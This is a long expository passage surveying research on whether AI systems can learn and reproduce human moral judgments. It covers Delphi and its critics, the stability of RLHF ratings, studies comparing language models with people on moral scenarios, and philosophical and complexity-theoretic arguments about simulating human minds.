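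The training data, the Commonsense Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgments from crowdworkers, people who do small online tasks for pay. The workers whose backgrounds are known were mostly educated, white and American. Many of the situations they judged came from an advice column and online forums, including one where people ask whether they have behaved badly.

Many of the collection's 1.7 million items are variations of the same rules. About 1.45 million come from a single source of 292,000 rules of thumb, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Jiang and colleagues turned each rule into several items by rephrasing it as a question, adding the situation behind it, or replacing a word such as "kind" with "rude" so that the correct answer became "no".

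Delphi started as a language model with 11 billion adjustable numbers, already trained to answer common-sense questions. This helped because moral judgments often depend on ordinary facts. For example, someone has to know about electricity to see why it is wrong to tell a child to touch a coin to an electric socket. Training on the Norm Bank then adjusted the numbers to make the crowdworkers' verdicts more probable, as in the lifeboat example but on a far larger scale.

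Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi on 1,000 situations that were not in its training data. Three human evaluators judged each answer, and at least two found it plausible in 92.8% of cases. This test is easier to pass than matching the original crowdworker's verdict, since more than one answer can be plausible.

The program needed surprisingly few examples to score well. On a slightly different measure, it scored 93.2% after training on all the data and 86.9% after training on 0.1% of the data, or about 1,400 items. Most of what it needed must have come from its earlier training on ordinary text, which presumably left far fewer candidate rules.

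### Combined contexts

A program could do well on common situations just by learning that "helping" is good and "killing" is bad. Jiang and colleagues therefore wrote 259 test situations that add context to simple acts. According to Delphi, killing a bear is wrong, killing a bear to save a child is okay, and killing a bear to please a child is wrong. It also labels mowing the lawn late at night as rude, but not if the neighbours can't hear it.

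Whenever the added context changed people's judgment, Delphi's verdict moved in the same direction, and in 74.5% of cases it moved by the right amount. Delphi thus learned many reversals of the kind Dancy describes, though no one had written them down for it. It also learned more from a training set that mixed plain acts such as "speaking" with fuller ones such as "speaking loudly in a library" than from a set seven times as large that contained only plain acts.

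But an earlier account, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), lists mistakes that few people would make. Delphi judged that practising the drums was "okay" at 12:00 and 12:15 but "rude" at 12:30. Torturing a cat in secret was "cruel", but torturing one "if others don't see it" was "okay". Genocide "if it creates jobs" was also "okay". The program had apparently learned that certain phrases usually accompany good acts, and it gave those phrases too much weight when they accompanied a terrible one. A test made of everyday situations like those in the training data contains few such sentences, so a program can score 92.8% and still make these errors.

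Jiang and colleagues also compared Delphi with general language models. GPT-3 (2020) scored 60.2% on the Norm Bank without examples and 82.8% when given some examples first. GPT-4 (2023) scored 79.5% without examples. The researchers concluded that general training had not fully taught these models to predict people's moral judgments. The comparison favoured Delphi, which had trained on more than a million items of the same kind. It is now only of historical interest, since later models have done much better on other tests of moral judgment.

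### Delphi's biases and the attempts to correct them

To test Delphi for prejudice, Jiang and colleagues combined 38 rights from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights with 213 kinds of people to make 8,094 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". They counted every output that contradicted a statement as a sign of bias. Delphi's outputs contradicted 1.3% of the statements overall, 6.1% of those about groups such as poor, homeless or rich people, and none of those about gender or sexual orientation.

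Some of these disagreements may be about facts. In many places homeless people don't enjoy all the rights in the Declaration in practice, and someone could reasonably disagree with a sentence that implies they do. When Jiang and colleagues changed "have the right" to "should have the right", the error rate fell to 0.2%, but errors about homeless people and people from North Korea remained.

Delphi's verdicts also reflected American customs. It labelled eating with the left hand in India "normal", though many people there consider it unclean. It did better with kissing someone on the cheek as a greeting, which it labelled normal in France and rude in Vietnam.

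In his later method, reflective equilibrium, Rawls also let principles correct common judgments. Jiang and colleagues tried two ways of adding a correction based on principles to Delphi. For the first, they selected 78,131 questions that visitors had asked Delphi, many of them about race, gender and other social identities, and paid crowdworkers to correct the answers. After retraining, the new version's answers contradicted 0.7% of the human-rights statements, down from 1.3%. The corrected answers in this version, Delphi+, still came from crowdworkers, but the researchers chose which questions to ask them.

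The second correction used explicit rules. The hybrid program splits a sentence into parts, rephrases it, and collects Delphi's verdicts on all the versions. It then applies ten rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain". If the verdicts contradict each other, the program looks for the set with the highest score and keeps it. A verdict on the whole sentence or a paraphrase adds 3 points, and a verdict on a part or from a rule adds 1. Each contradiction avoided adds 1 more.

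Suppose Delphi approves of a genocide "for the greater good" but condemns both a paraphrase and the word "genocide" alone, and two of Gert's rules also condemn the genocide. Keeping all five verdicts earns 3 + 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 9 points. Dropping the approval leaves 6 points but earns 4 more for avoiding four contradictions, for a total of 10. The program therefore drops the approval, and its final verdict is that the genocide is wrong.

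This resembles a small, mechanical version of reflective equilibrium, but with an important difference: the researchers set the points in advance, based on what worked on test cases. The hybrid's accuracy was 3.7% higher than Delphi's on hard, morally charged questions from visitors, and 2.0% lower on the Norm Bank. Researchers can also see which rule or part of a sentence led to the hybrid's verdict.

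### Is a prediction of moral opinion a moral judgment?

Delphi had many critics. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) argue in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language* that the task of learning moral judgments from data is misconceived and that no such program would be safe "at any accuracy". At best, they say, it can mimic the judgments of the population that supplied the data, at the time they supplied it.

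They also doubt that all the data are about morality. Delphi's verdict on drinking soy milk with a soy allergy was "it's bad", and its verdict on drinking coffee while pregnant was "you shouldn't", but both are medical advice. The program gave the same answer about a Mormon drinking coffee, which is a matter of religious law.

Talat and colleagues mainly object that Delphi presents average opinion as ethics. They argue that moral questions don't have checkable answers like the weight of an ox, which a crowd's average guess closely matched in a famous contest. Majorities in parts of Europe hold prejudices against Roma people, and majorities once accepted slavery. Such views changed because people argued about them, which nobody can do with an average. Talat and colleagues call the result "populism without democracy". They add that when a program recombines the judgments of thousands of crowdworkers,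 it is unclear who is responsible for its verdicts.

In a revised version of their earlier paper, Jiang and colleagues answer that Delphi only describes what people think, and they don't recommend it as a source of moral advice. Similarly, the social scientists who run the World Values Survey, which has published moral opinions from many countries since 1981, don't endorse the opinions they report.

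They also reject the complaint that contradictory data make the project incoherent, because reflective equilibrium starts from conflicting judgments too. If there are moral truths, averaging many judgments might even get close to them, as averaging many guesses gets close to the number of marbles in a jar.

The comparison with a survey fits the research better than it fits the program. A survey reports what share of people in a country hold a view, so readers can see how divided they are. Delphi answers "it's wrong" without indicating who thinks so. Jiang and colleagues also suggest uses that go beyond description, such as steering a story-writing program towards more moral plots, where the predictions determine which sentences readers see.

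A historian can report that most people in a certain city thought slavery acceptable without endorsing that view, and a program could phrase its predictions the same way. Talat and colleagues therefore go too far in claiming that producing a moral judgment always means endorsing it.

The critics have the stronger case on averaging. Averaging works well for guesses about marbles if about as many people guess too high as too low, but people in one society tend to share prejudices, so averaging their judgments doesn't cancel those prejudices out. This is true whether or not there are moral truths for an average to approach.

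### How language models learn from ratings

Today's language models also learn from human judgments, mostly judgments of their own answers. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then fit a preference model, called a reward model, to these choices. It is usually a neural network that scores each answer, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the gap between two scores into the probability that a rater will prefer one answer to the other. Finally, the developers adjust the language model so that its answers score higher.

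Suppose someone asks how to read a partner's private messages. The reward model gives a polite refusal a score of 1.2 and a set of instructions a score of 0.4. The gap of 0.8 corresponds to a predicted probability of 0.69 that a rater will prefer the refusal. Training widens the gap a little if the rater does prefer the refusal, and narrows it by more if the rater prefers the instructions, because that choice had a lower predicted probability. The language model then learns to refuse such requests, and probably similar requests that no rater saw.

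The rater in this example never had to say whether reading a partner's messages is wrong. The scores mix moral opinions with opinions about clarity, politeness and usefulness, and nobody separates them. Developers also rely increasingly on tasks with checkable answers and on ratings from other language models. But human preferences remain central to safety training, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026).

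### How stable are the ratings?

Ghafouri and colleagues ask whether the ratings express real preferences. In two collections where people rated answers or requests on scales up to 100, they looked for pairs of ratings that one person had given to the same or very similar material. The two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 20% of the pairs in one collection and 36% in the other.

One rater saw the greeting "Hello" with the same friendly reply three times, and scored the reply 10, 50 and 100. Another saw two requests for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor that differed only in technical wording, and rated one 100 for harmfulness and the other 0.

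Ghafouri and colleagues tried to explain 44 cases in which someone rated the same exchange very differently on different occasions. They attributed 57% to the rater having no opinion, as with the greeting. In another 32%, the rater seemed to have made up a view on the spot. For example, one person rated a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model twice, giving it 87 one time and 54 the other, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. These percentages describe only ratings that were already known to be unstable, and the reasons are the researchers' interpretations.

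Ghafouri and colleagues found that more consistent raters judged requests to be more harmful, by about 13 points on average. Enough ratings would average out random errors, but not a systematic difference like this one. Removing the least consistent raters changed the majority's verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of requests.

Ghafouri and colleagues conclude that inconsistency biases the data towards permissiveness, but at least part of the pattern has a simpler explanation. Someone who rates almost every dangerous request close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters may look reliable just because they use one end of the scale. The researchers acknowledge that nobody yet knows whether removing the inconsistent raters would produce a better reward model.

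The effect on training by pairwise comparison may also be smaller than these figures suggest. A rater whose score for an answer drops from 87 to 54 will still prefer it to an answer they score at 20. But even consistent raters can give a program misleading data. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, each may give the same rating every time, but the average of their ratings will measure neither quality. Repeating the questions, as researchers did with the choices between kidney patients, would not reveal this problem.

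### When raters and designers want different things

In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when designers want a program to follow one moral theory but train it on ordinary people's judgments. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a driverless car can't avoid a collision and must stay on course, swerve left or swerve right. The intended standard was utilitarian, so the correct action was the one that injured the fewest pedestrians.

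Mbrice and colleagues had two college students with no training in moral philosophy compare pairs of driving manoeuvres and choose the more ethical one. They fitted a Bradley–Terry reward model to the students' choices and trained a driving program mainly on the model's scores. The program picked the utilitarian action in only 42.5% of the test scenarios. When the researchers removed the human feedback and rewarded the program directly, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%.

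According to Mbrice and colleagues, the program sacrificed the car's own passengers in many of the scenarios it got wrong because the students had rewarded apparent heroism over saving the most people. On this interpretation, the program learned "human ethics as humans practice it", and its low score isn't a failure of learning. The students were asked which manoeuvre was more ethical and had no reason to give utilitarian answers.

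The evidence for this interpretation is thin. Mbrice and colleagues report what the program did but not what the students chose, so readers can't check whether the students favoured heroism. A taste for heroism also doesn't explain why the program swerved right but never left, although left was correct in half of the scenarios. The caption of one of the paper's graphs instead attributes the problem to a reward model that had fitted the noise in the students' answers. With only two raters, a few careless or unusual choices could have a large effect. Publishing the students' choices would help to settle the matter by showing how often they preferred the self-sacrificing manoeuvre.

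## How closely do language models match human moral judgments?

Language models can predict moral opinion very well, even though they learn about morality mostly as a by-product of training on text and ratings. *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) tested GPT-3.5 on 464 short scenarios from five published papers, with acts ranging from yelling at a server to saving someone from an oncoming car. The model's ratings of how moral each act was had a correlation of 0.95 with people's average ratings. GPT-3.5 also did better on these scenarios than Delphi, a model trained specifically for moral judgment. Dillion and colleagues checked that GPT-3.5 had not simply memorised the scenarios.

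They called the finding "just one anecdote" and noted exceptions. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, for instance, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Both acts involve competing considerations, such as loyalty and good sportsmanship.

Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared the moral ratings of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with those of 940 people on 60 situations. According to Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026), the ratings were highly correlated but differed clearly in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse. Ratings can be highly correlated and still differ because correlation measures whether they rise and fall together, not whether they are equal. If people rate three acts −2, 0 and 2,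 and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is a perfect 1, though the model is two points off on two of the three.

These comparisons all use people's average judgments. A model could match the averages without reflecting how much people disagree. It could also match both the averages and the level of disagreement on familiar cases while responding to different features of those cases than people do.

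### Changing a few words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, suspected that GPT-3.5 did well because its training data contained many similar sentences. They took 30 of the scenarios and changed a few words in each, so that the text stayed almost the same but the meaning changed. About half of 374 Americans rated the original versions and the rest rated the new ones, from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four language models rated both. Here are two of the pairs:

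| Act | People's average | GPT-4o-mini's average |
|---|---|---|
| Taking a shortcut on a marathon course in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Running on a marathon course in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigning to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

GPT-4o-mini apparently rated running a marathon as if it were cheating. Its average stayed on the same side of zero in all 30 pairs, while people's average changed sides in eight. The other models reacted more to the new wording, but all of them moved less than people did, and their agreement with people fell sharply:

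| | Correlation with people, original scenarios | Correlation with people, reworded scenarios | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| People | | | 2.20 |

The correlations for the original scenarios are less impressive than they look. People gave the 16 good acts averages between 2.4 and 3.4 and the 14 bad acts averages between −3.5 and −2.0, with nothing in between. A program that gave every good act +3 and every bad act −3 would also have a correlation of 0.99 with people, without distinguishing a minor wrong from a serious one. (Dillion and colleagues' full set covered a wider range, so their 0.95 was harder to achieve.)

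Greater disagreement among people explains little of the drop in correlations for the reworded scenarios. The typical standard deviation of people's ratings rose from about 1.6 to 2.2 points, which makes the average ratings noisier. But the average of nearly 190 people's ratings is usually accurate to within about 0.3 points, so a model that predicted the true averages perfectly would still have had a correlation of about 0.99. The new averages are also closer together, which makes a high correlation harder to get. Even so, if GPT-4o-mini's errors had been no larger than on the original scenarios, its correlation would have been about 0.95 instead of 0.53.

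A better objection is that some of the human ratings are odd too. People gave an average of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection", which suggests that some of them missed the change from "cross" to "into". They gave an average of −0.06 to a man who blocked his wife from leaving Earth or interacting with aliens, while GPT-4o-mini gave −3.67. Perhaps people answered zero because the sentence made no sense to them. A harsh rating doesn't seem unreasonable for a husband who controls where his wife goes and whom she meets.

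Schröder and colleagues conclude that language models generalise by similarity of text rather than meaning. That describes GPT-4o-mini well, at least on these items, but it fits Llama less well. Rewording the items changed Llama's ratings by more than a point on average, and the correlation between its original and reworded ratings (0.80) was not significantly higher than people's (0.54) after a correction for multiple tests. Delphi could also distinguish killing a bear to save a child from killing a bear to please a child.

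All four models are several generations old, and GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even at release. Schröder and colleagues say that larger models confuse opposites less often than earlier ones did. The best current models are unlikely to condemn people for running marathons, but these results don't show how much of the gap has closed. A repeat would ideally use newly written pairs, because the published ones may now be in the training data. The experiment does show that a model can have a correlation of 0.99 with human judgments on familiar scenarios and still fail seriously on slightly altered ones, so it can reproduce people's answers on a set of cases without computing the same function.

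### Centaur

It is a little surprising that Centaur did no better than Llama, because its makers designed it to predict people's behaviour. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024, *Centaur*) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B, which means they trained it further on more specialised data. The data came from 160 psychological experiments in which about 60,000 people made 10.7 million choices. The researchers wrote out each experiment in English and trained the model to predict only the words that recorded people's choices. They left Llama's own parameters (its adjustable numbers) unchanged and added new ones, equal in number to 0.15% of the originals.

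When tested on people whose answers it was not trained on, Centaur typically assigned a probability of about 0.64 to the option a person chose, compared with 0.56 for Llama and 0.57 for models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments. (These are geometric means, which I calculated from the average log-likelihoods.) Centaur also predicted choices in kinds of experiment missing from its training data, including one on moral decisions.

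On the reworded scenarios, however, Centaur's ratings correlated at 0.92 with Llama's and only 0.61 with people's. Centaur seems to have kept Llama's way of reading the sentences, including its mistakes. The small number of new parameters may be part of the reason, but small additions can change a model's behaviour a great deal, and the training data seem a more likely explanation. Experiments on gambling, memory and learning from reward can teach a model a lot about how people choose, but not much about why the word "rightfully" matters when judging a campaign for prisoners.

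### Are the models inconsistent in the same way as people?

Human moral judgments depend partly on the order and wording in which cases are presented, so a model that copied people perfectly would share those weaknesses. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) found that language models exaggerate one human bias and have another that people lack. The first study gave 22 realistic dilemmas to several models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. In dilemmas that set self-interest against the common good, the models were more altruistic than people. Other dilemmas set a moral rule against a calculation of costs and benefits. People tend to prefer harm that results from doing nothing to harm that results from acting, and the models showed this omission bias more strongly.

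A second study, with 490 people, confirmed the stronger omission bias. Cheung and colleagues also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" whatever the question, a bias that people in the study did not have. A model with this bias might say no when a woman asks whether she should take her father off life support, and no again when she asks whether she should keep him on it, contradicting its first answer.

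Details that have nothing to do with morality can also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers. They concluded that earlier findings about models' moral preferences, which relied on such questions, do not hold up.

In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026) report contradiction rates of up to 78% when models answer differently worded questions about the same situation. They wrote four scenarios and asked about each one in three ways under each of three moral theories (duty-based ethics, utilitarianism and virtue ethics). With the help of another AI system and human annotators, they translated the answers of three small open models into formal logic and checked pairs of answers for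 conflicts.

The 78% comes from one scenario under one theory, where seven of nine pairs conflicted. Across all scenarios and theories, Nokhiz and colleagues' tables show conflicts in 19 of 108 pairs, or about 18%. Some of these hardly look like contradictions. In the scenario with the highest rate, someone tells their dying mother, who has dementia, that her late husband is at the grocery store. One question criticised the lie and another the truth. Llama answered both times that the lie could be compassionate. The researchers counted a conflict because the verdict depended on motives and consequences in one answer and on weighing honesty against harm in the other. Most people who gave both answers would probably consider them much the same.

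More recent models also fail a stricter test, though on prices rather than moral questions. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) gave six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, descriptions of what a customer wants from a flight, an apartment or a hotel room. They asked the models for the most the customer would pay for each offer. In separate questions, they asked how much one offer's price would have to change for the customer to find it exactly as attractive as another.

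The answers should be consistent with each other. If a customer would pay at most $300 for room A and $250 for room B, and both cost $200, then B has to become $50 cheaper to be as attractive as A. If a model outputs $10 instead, no single utility function can produce all three answers, at least if a dollar is always worth the same to the customer. Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times and averaged the answers so that random variation would not look like a contradiction.

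For Claude Opus 4.8, the two methods disagreed by more than chance could easily explain in 41 of 48 comparisons, and in six they clearly favoured opposite offers. For GPT-5.5, they disagreed by that much in 40 comparisons and clearly favoured opposite offers in one. Ford and colleagues also found the utility function that came closest to each model's answers. Its typical error was 2% to 6% of the price for flights and apartments, but 19% to 45% for hotels.

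People might do no better, since the jurors in the pyjama and bank cases were inconsistent in much the same way. Ford and colleagues did not test people, but they suggest asking people and models the same questions. The war dilemmas that Guzmán and colleagues used would suit a test of moral judgments, because we already know that most people answer them without violating the axiom.

### Matching the spread of opinion

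If 89% of people think it permissible to turn the trolley, a model that always answers "permissible" matches the majority view every time, but its answers don't show that 11% of people disagree. To match the spread of opinion, the model would have to answer "impermissible" 11% of the time, or predict the percentages correctly when asked.

Early models matched human moral judgments poorly. *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model* describes an attempt to repeat 14 psychological studies with GPT-3.5 in place of the human participants.

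"Diminished Diversity-of-Thought in a Standard Large Language Model" reports that six of its 14 studies could not be analysed, because GPT-3.5 gave almost the same answer every time to questions about politics, economics and moral philosophy. Dillion and colleagues also warned of this lack of variation, and said that any one language model can stand in for only a single participant.

One person who answered the same question a hundred times wouldn't vary much either, so it is fairer to have a model play many different people. Wu and Dreher (2026) did this with five models in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*. In their scenario, a doctor discovers fraudulent billing and either keeps quiet or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. For each version of the scenario, every model answered as 200 imaginary people, whose age,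 sex and student status matched those of the human participants in an earlier study.

These descriptions made little difference. An age gap of nearly 16 years changed the models' ratings by at most 0.22 points on a six-point scale. The published human data don't include each participant's age, so the effect may be small in people as well. But the models' ratings also clustered at the top of the scale. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of the answers were the maximum on all three questions about the doctor's sense of duty.

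Dolan (2026) reports on a study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in which language models also overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of other cultures. A model could therefore match the average American's moral judgments but misjudge those of most people in the world.

Training a language model on individual people's choices may help it reproduce the variety in their moral judgments. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model trained this way, on a task that separates model-free from model-based learning. Some people rely on one, some on the other, and many on a mixture. When Centaur did the task by itself many times, its runs showed a similar range. The task has nothing to do with morality, but the result shows that a language model can learn to reproduce variety as well as an average.

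### Responding to the same reasons

The doctor's case also shows how similar verdicts can go with different views of a person's motives. People and models both rated the doctor's moral character, and how far the doctor acted from duty, a wish to help others, self-interest or hostility towards a colleague. The table shows how much the average ratings changed, on the six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of keeping quiet:

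| | Moral character | Duty | Wish to help | Hostility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +1.23 | +2.55 | −0.01 | +0.66 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1.12 | +1.74 | +1.74 | −0.20 |
| GPT-4o | +2.27 | +3.62 | +2.60 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +2.21 | +4.95 | +2.15 | +0.49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.62 | +0.62 | +0.65 | +0.26 |
| gpt-oss-120b | +2.61 | +3.93 | +3.52 | −0.38 |

People and all five models rated the character of the doctor who spoke up more highly. People thought this doctor acted out of duty, saw no greater wish to help, and suspected more hostility. All five models rated the doctor as more eager to help, and three rated the doctor as less hostile. The contrast is most striking for DeepSeek-V3, because its character rating changed by almost the same amount as people's despite this difference over motives.

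People who saw more hostility in the doctor also rated the doctor's character lower. This link was significantly weaker in four of the five models. Wu and Dreher note that ratings crowded at the top of a scale can artificially weaken such links. They also stress that participants rated motives and character together, so the data can't show that anyone inferred a motive first and based the character rating on it.

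Asking for explanations doesn't solve this problem, because a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its answer. The same is true of people, as Hauser's respondents showed when they tried to justify their trolley verdicts. People may also like an explanation for reasons other than its accuracy. Schröder and colleagues mention a 2025 study in which participants rated GPT-4o's moral reasoning slightly above that of an expert ethicist, which shows that the model writes persuasively but not how it reached its verdicts.

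A more informative test changes one feature of a case at a time and checks whether the model's verdict changes when people's does. The rewording experiment worked this way, and so did the experiment with higher stakes, in which GPT-4's answers shifted in the same direction as people's on most questions. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding positive emotions to everyday situations raised models' ratings of how acceptable they were by up to 1.21 points on a seven-point scale, and adding negative emotions lowered them by up to 1.15. Whether these shifts match human judgment depends on how much the same additions would change people's ratings.

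Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, in *Beyond Verdicts*, surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the ethical abilities of language models, and found that the papers mainly checked whether models matched human judgments on carefully chosen scenarios. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, which researchers from Google DeepMind and several universities published in *Nature* in 2026, distinguishes moral performance, which is giving morally appropriate answers, from moral competence, which is giving them because of the morally relevant considerations. Competence matters for predicting what a model will do in new situations.

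Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, object that the usual scenarios already point out which facts matter. A model that reads about a man taking a shortcut to win a marathon doesn't have to pick the shortcut out of a long account of the race. They propose testing whether a model can find the relevant features itself, weigh them, explain why they count, combine them into a judgment and notice when relevant information is missing. A careful judge given only the sentence about a campaign to free some prisoners, for example, would first ask what the prisoners had done.

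## Does reproducing moral judgment require simulating a human mind?

Nobody has written down a general method for telling which facts matter to a moral judgment, although hardly anyone judging a campaign to free prisoners would ask what the prisoners had for breakfast. Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that people predict each other's thoughts by thinking the matter through themselves, as the other person would, and not by using such a method. If a program has to do the same, it can reproduce moral judgment only by simulating a mind, which means going through the same steps as a person's thinking.

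### Heal's argument

Jane Heal, a Cambridge philosopher, contributed to a debate about how people understand one another. Supporters of the "theory theory" think people rely on mostly unconscious knowledge about how minds work, while supporters of the simulation theory think people use their own minds as models of other people's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* (1997) compares the first method to predicting how an aeroplane will fly by applying the laws of aerodynamics, and the second to building a model and testing it.

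Suppose Omar has promised to help a neighbour move house, and his sister then asks for a lift to an important interview at the same time. Ines wants to predict whether Omar will think it wrong to let the neighbour down. Heal accepts that Ines may know some general truths about minds, such as that beliefs and desires lead to actions. But she thinks Ines can't work out from those truths alone what Omar will conclude from his particular beliefs. To find out, Ines has to consider the promise and the interview herself and see what seems to follow.

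Heal's main reason is the frame problem, the difficulty of specifying in advance which of the many things a thinker knows bear on a question. Attempts to state a theory of ordinary reasoning keep running into this problem. If people predicted each other using a theory, they would all have solved it unconsciously as small children. In a later chapter, *Understanding Other Minds from the Inside* (1998), Heal adds that such a theory would be immensely complex. Someone who simulates needs only a mind similar enough to the other person's and a way to make it work in parallel, not a description of how minds work.

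If nobody can state the theory, no programmer can write it into a machine. Heal's claim, though, is about how ordinary people understand each other. She says she has not shown that a theory of thinking is impossible, and she doesn't conclude that a machine must think as people do. She also limits her claim to working out some of a person's thoughts from others. It doesn't apply, for example, to predicting whether a fairground ride will make someone feel sick.

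Nichols and Stich (1998), in *Rethinking Co-cognition*, object that people can predict thoughts they cannot think themselves. In their example, Pam follows an invented religion whose terms mean nothing to Jack. Jack learns that Pam believes a hostile "bekong" is trying to undermine Sam's "Clear", but he cannot tell whether she expects Sam to lose it. A friend then tells him that Pam believes hostile bekongs always succeed unless something "debinates" the victim, that only Sam's "kong" could do that, and that kongs never do it for people in Sam's condition. Jack can now work out that Pam expects Sam to lose his Clear, although he still doesn't understand what that means.

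Heal had answered that Jack does share the logical form of Pam's thoughts. But that is not much to share, and any computer can handle logical form. A better reply is that the friend told Jack exactly the beliefs he needed, so someone had already selected them from everything Pam believes. Heal thinks no theory can explain that selection. The example shows that Jack can finish the reasoning without sharing Pam's thoughts once he has the relevant considerations, but it doesn't show how he could have found them.

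Trained neural networks also weaken the argument. Heal contrasts thinking a matter through with applying a theory that people could state. But a network can pick out the relevant facts in a long story using billions of numbers that no one can read as a theory, so the frame problem doesn't show that it must think the matter through as Ines does.

### Concepts that depend on how people think

In 2013 Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord, who build computer models of human reasoning, gave another reason to model the human mind closely. A machine that makes moral judgments needs concepts such as free will, personhood and responsibility. Philosophers disagree about what these are, and Bello and Bringsjord didn't expect them to agree. They proposed using ordinary people's concepts instead, and argued that these may depend on how the human mind is built.

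Bello and Bringsjord tried this on people's intuitions about the self and about who is responsible for causing something. People's intuitions vary, and they suggested that much of the variation arises from how mindreading, or inferring what others think and feel, interacts with the way people organise their concepts. They took an existing program that models mindreading and added psychological distance, the idea that people think more abstractly about remote things. They described their results as initial.

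If they are right, anyone who wants to predict how people assign responsibility has good reason to study these mechanisms. But they modelled only a few mechanisms, not a whole mind. A program might also learn where people draw the boundaries of a concept without sharing the mechanisms that led people to draw them there. Sharing those mechanisms might help more with explaining judgments. Bello and Bringsjord doubted that a machine following some general ethical theory could both always do the right thing and explain its behaviour in terms a person would understand.

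### A theorem about learning from behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a theoretical tool for cognitive science* (2024), Iris van Rooij and colleagues make the much stronger claim that they have proved it intractable to create systems with human-like cognition. They conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are at best "decoys".

The theorem is about an imaginary engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to learn a human-like program from examples. Each example pairs a situation with something a person did in it. Ingenia can draw as many examples as she has time for, and the program she is looking for must not exceed a certain length. The standard of success is very low, since the program only has to do slightly better than guessing:

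chance of a human-like response ≥ (number of human-like responses ÷ number of possible responses) + ε

Suppose two of the eight possible responses to a dilemma are human-like, so guessing succeeds 25% of the time. A program must beat guessing by a margin ε, which can shrink as the description of the situation gets longer, but no faster than the inverse of some fixed power of its length n. A margin of 1/n² is allowed, so if the situation takes 100 bits to describe, a success rate of 25.01% would be enough. Ingenia's method doesn't have to find such a program every time. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that if the task is intractable under such easy conditions, it must be at least as hard in the real world.

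The proof relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. Somebody receives strings of bits, each labeled 0 or 1, and is guaranteed that either a short, fast program predicts every label or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. The task is to say which is true. A result about NP-hardness that Shuichi Hirahara published in 2022 gives computer scientists good reason to think this problem is intractable. But a learning method like Ingenia's would make it easy. One could run the method on the strings and test the resulting program on some new ones. If the program beat a coin toss, the labels would be predictable, and if the method kept failing, they would not. So if Perfect-vs-Chance is intractable, no tractable method can do what Ingenia wants.

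Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replies that van Rooij and colleagues switch between two kinds of data. They introduce the problem with records of human behaviour, but their proof needs a method that works on examples from any source that a computer can sample quickly, including the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance. A method could learn human behaviour well but fail on those strings. If the examples can come from anywhere, the theorem shows only that some simple rules can't be learned from examples, which computer scientists have known for decades.

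Guerzhoy points out that the same proof would work if one replaced human behaviour with labels for the photographs in ImageNet, a large collection used to test image recognition. Programs learned to label those photographs well in 2012. The proof would also work for the easy task of telling whether an image's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure that a learning method can exploit. For example, chess players almost always follow the rules. The known examples of unlearnable data come from sources such as cryptographic hash functions, which scramble their input so thoroughly that nobody can recover it from the output. Someone could try to repair the proof by pointing out that people can also carry out such procedures with pencil and paper, though they don't do so when making moral judgments. Guerzhoy answers that learning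 may become easier if the data include the intermediate steps. If the data leave out a secret key that the person was using, the program will fail, but only because it lacks that information.

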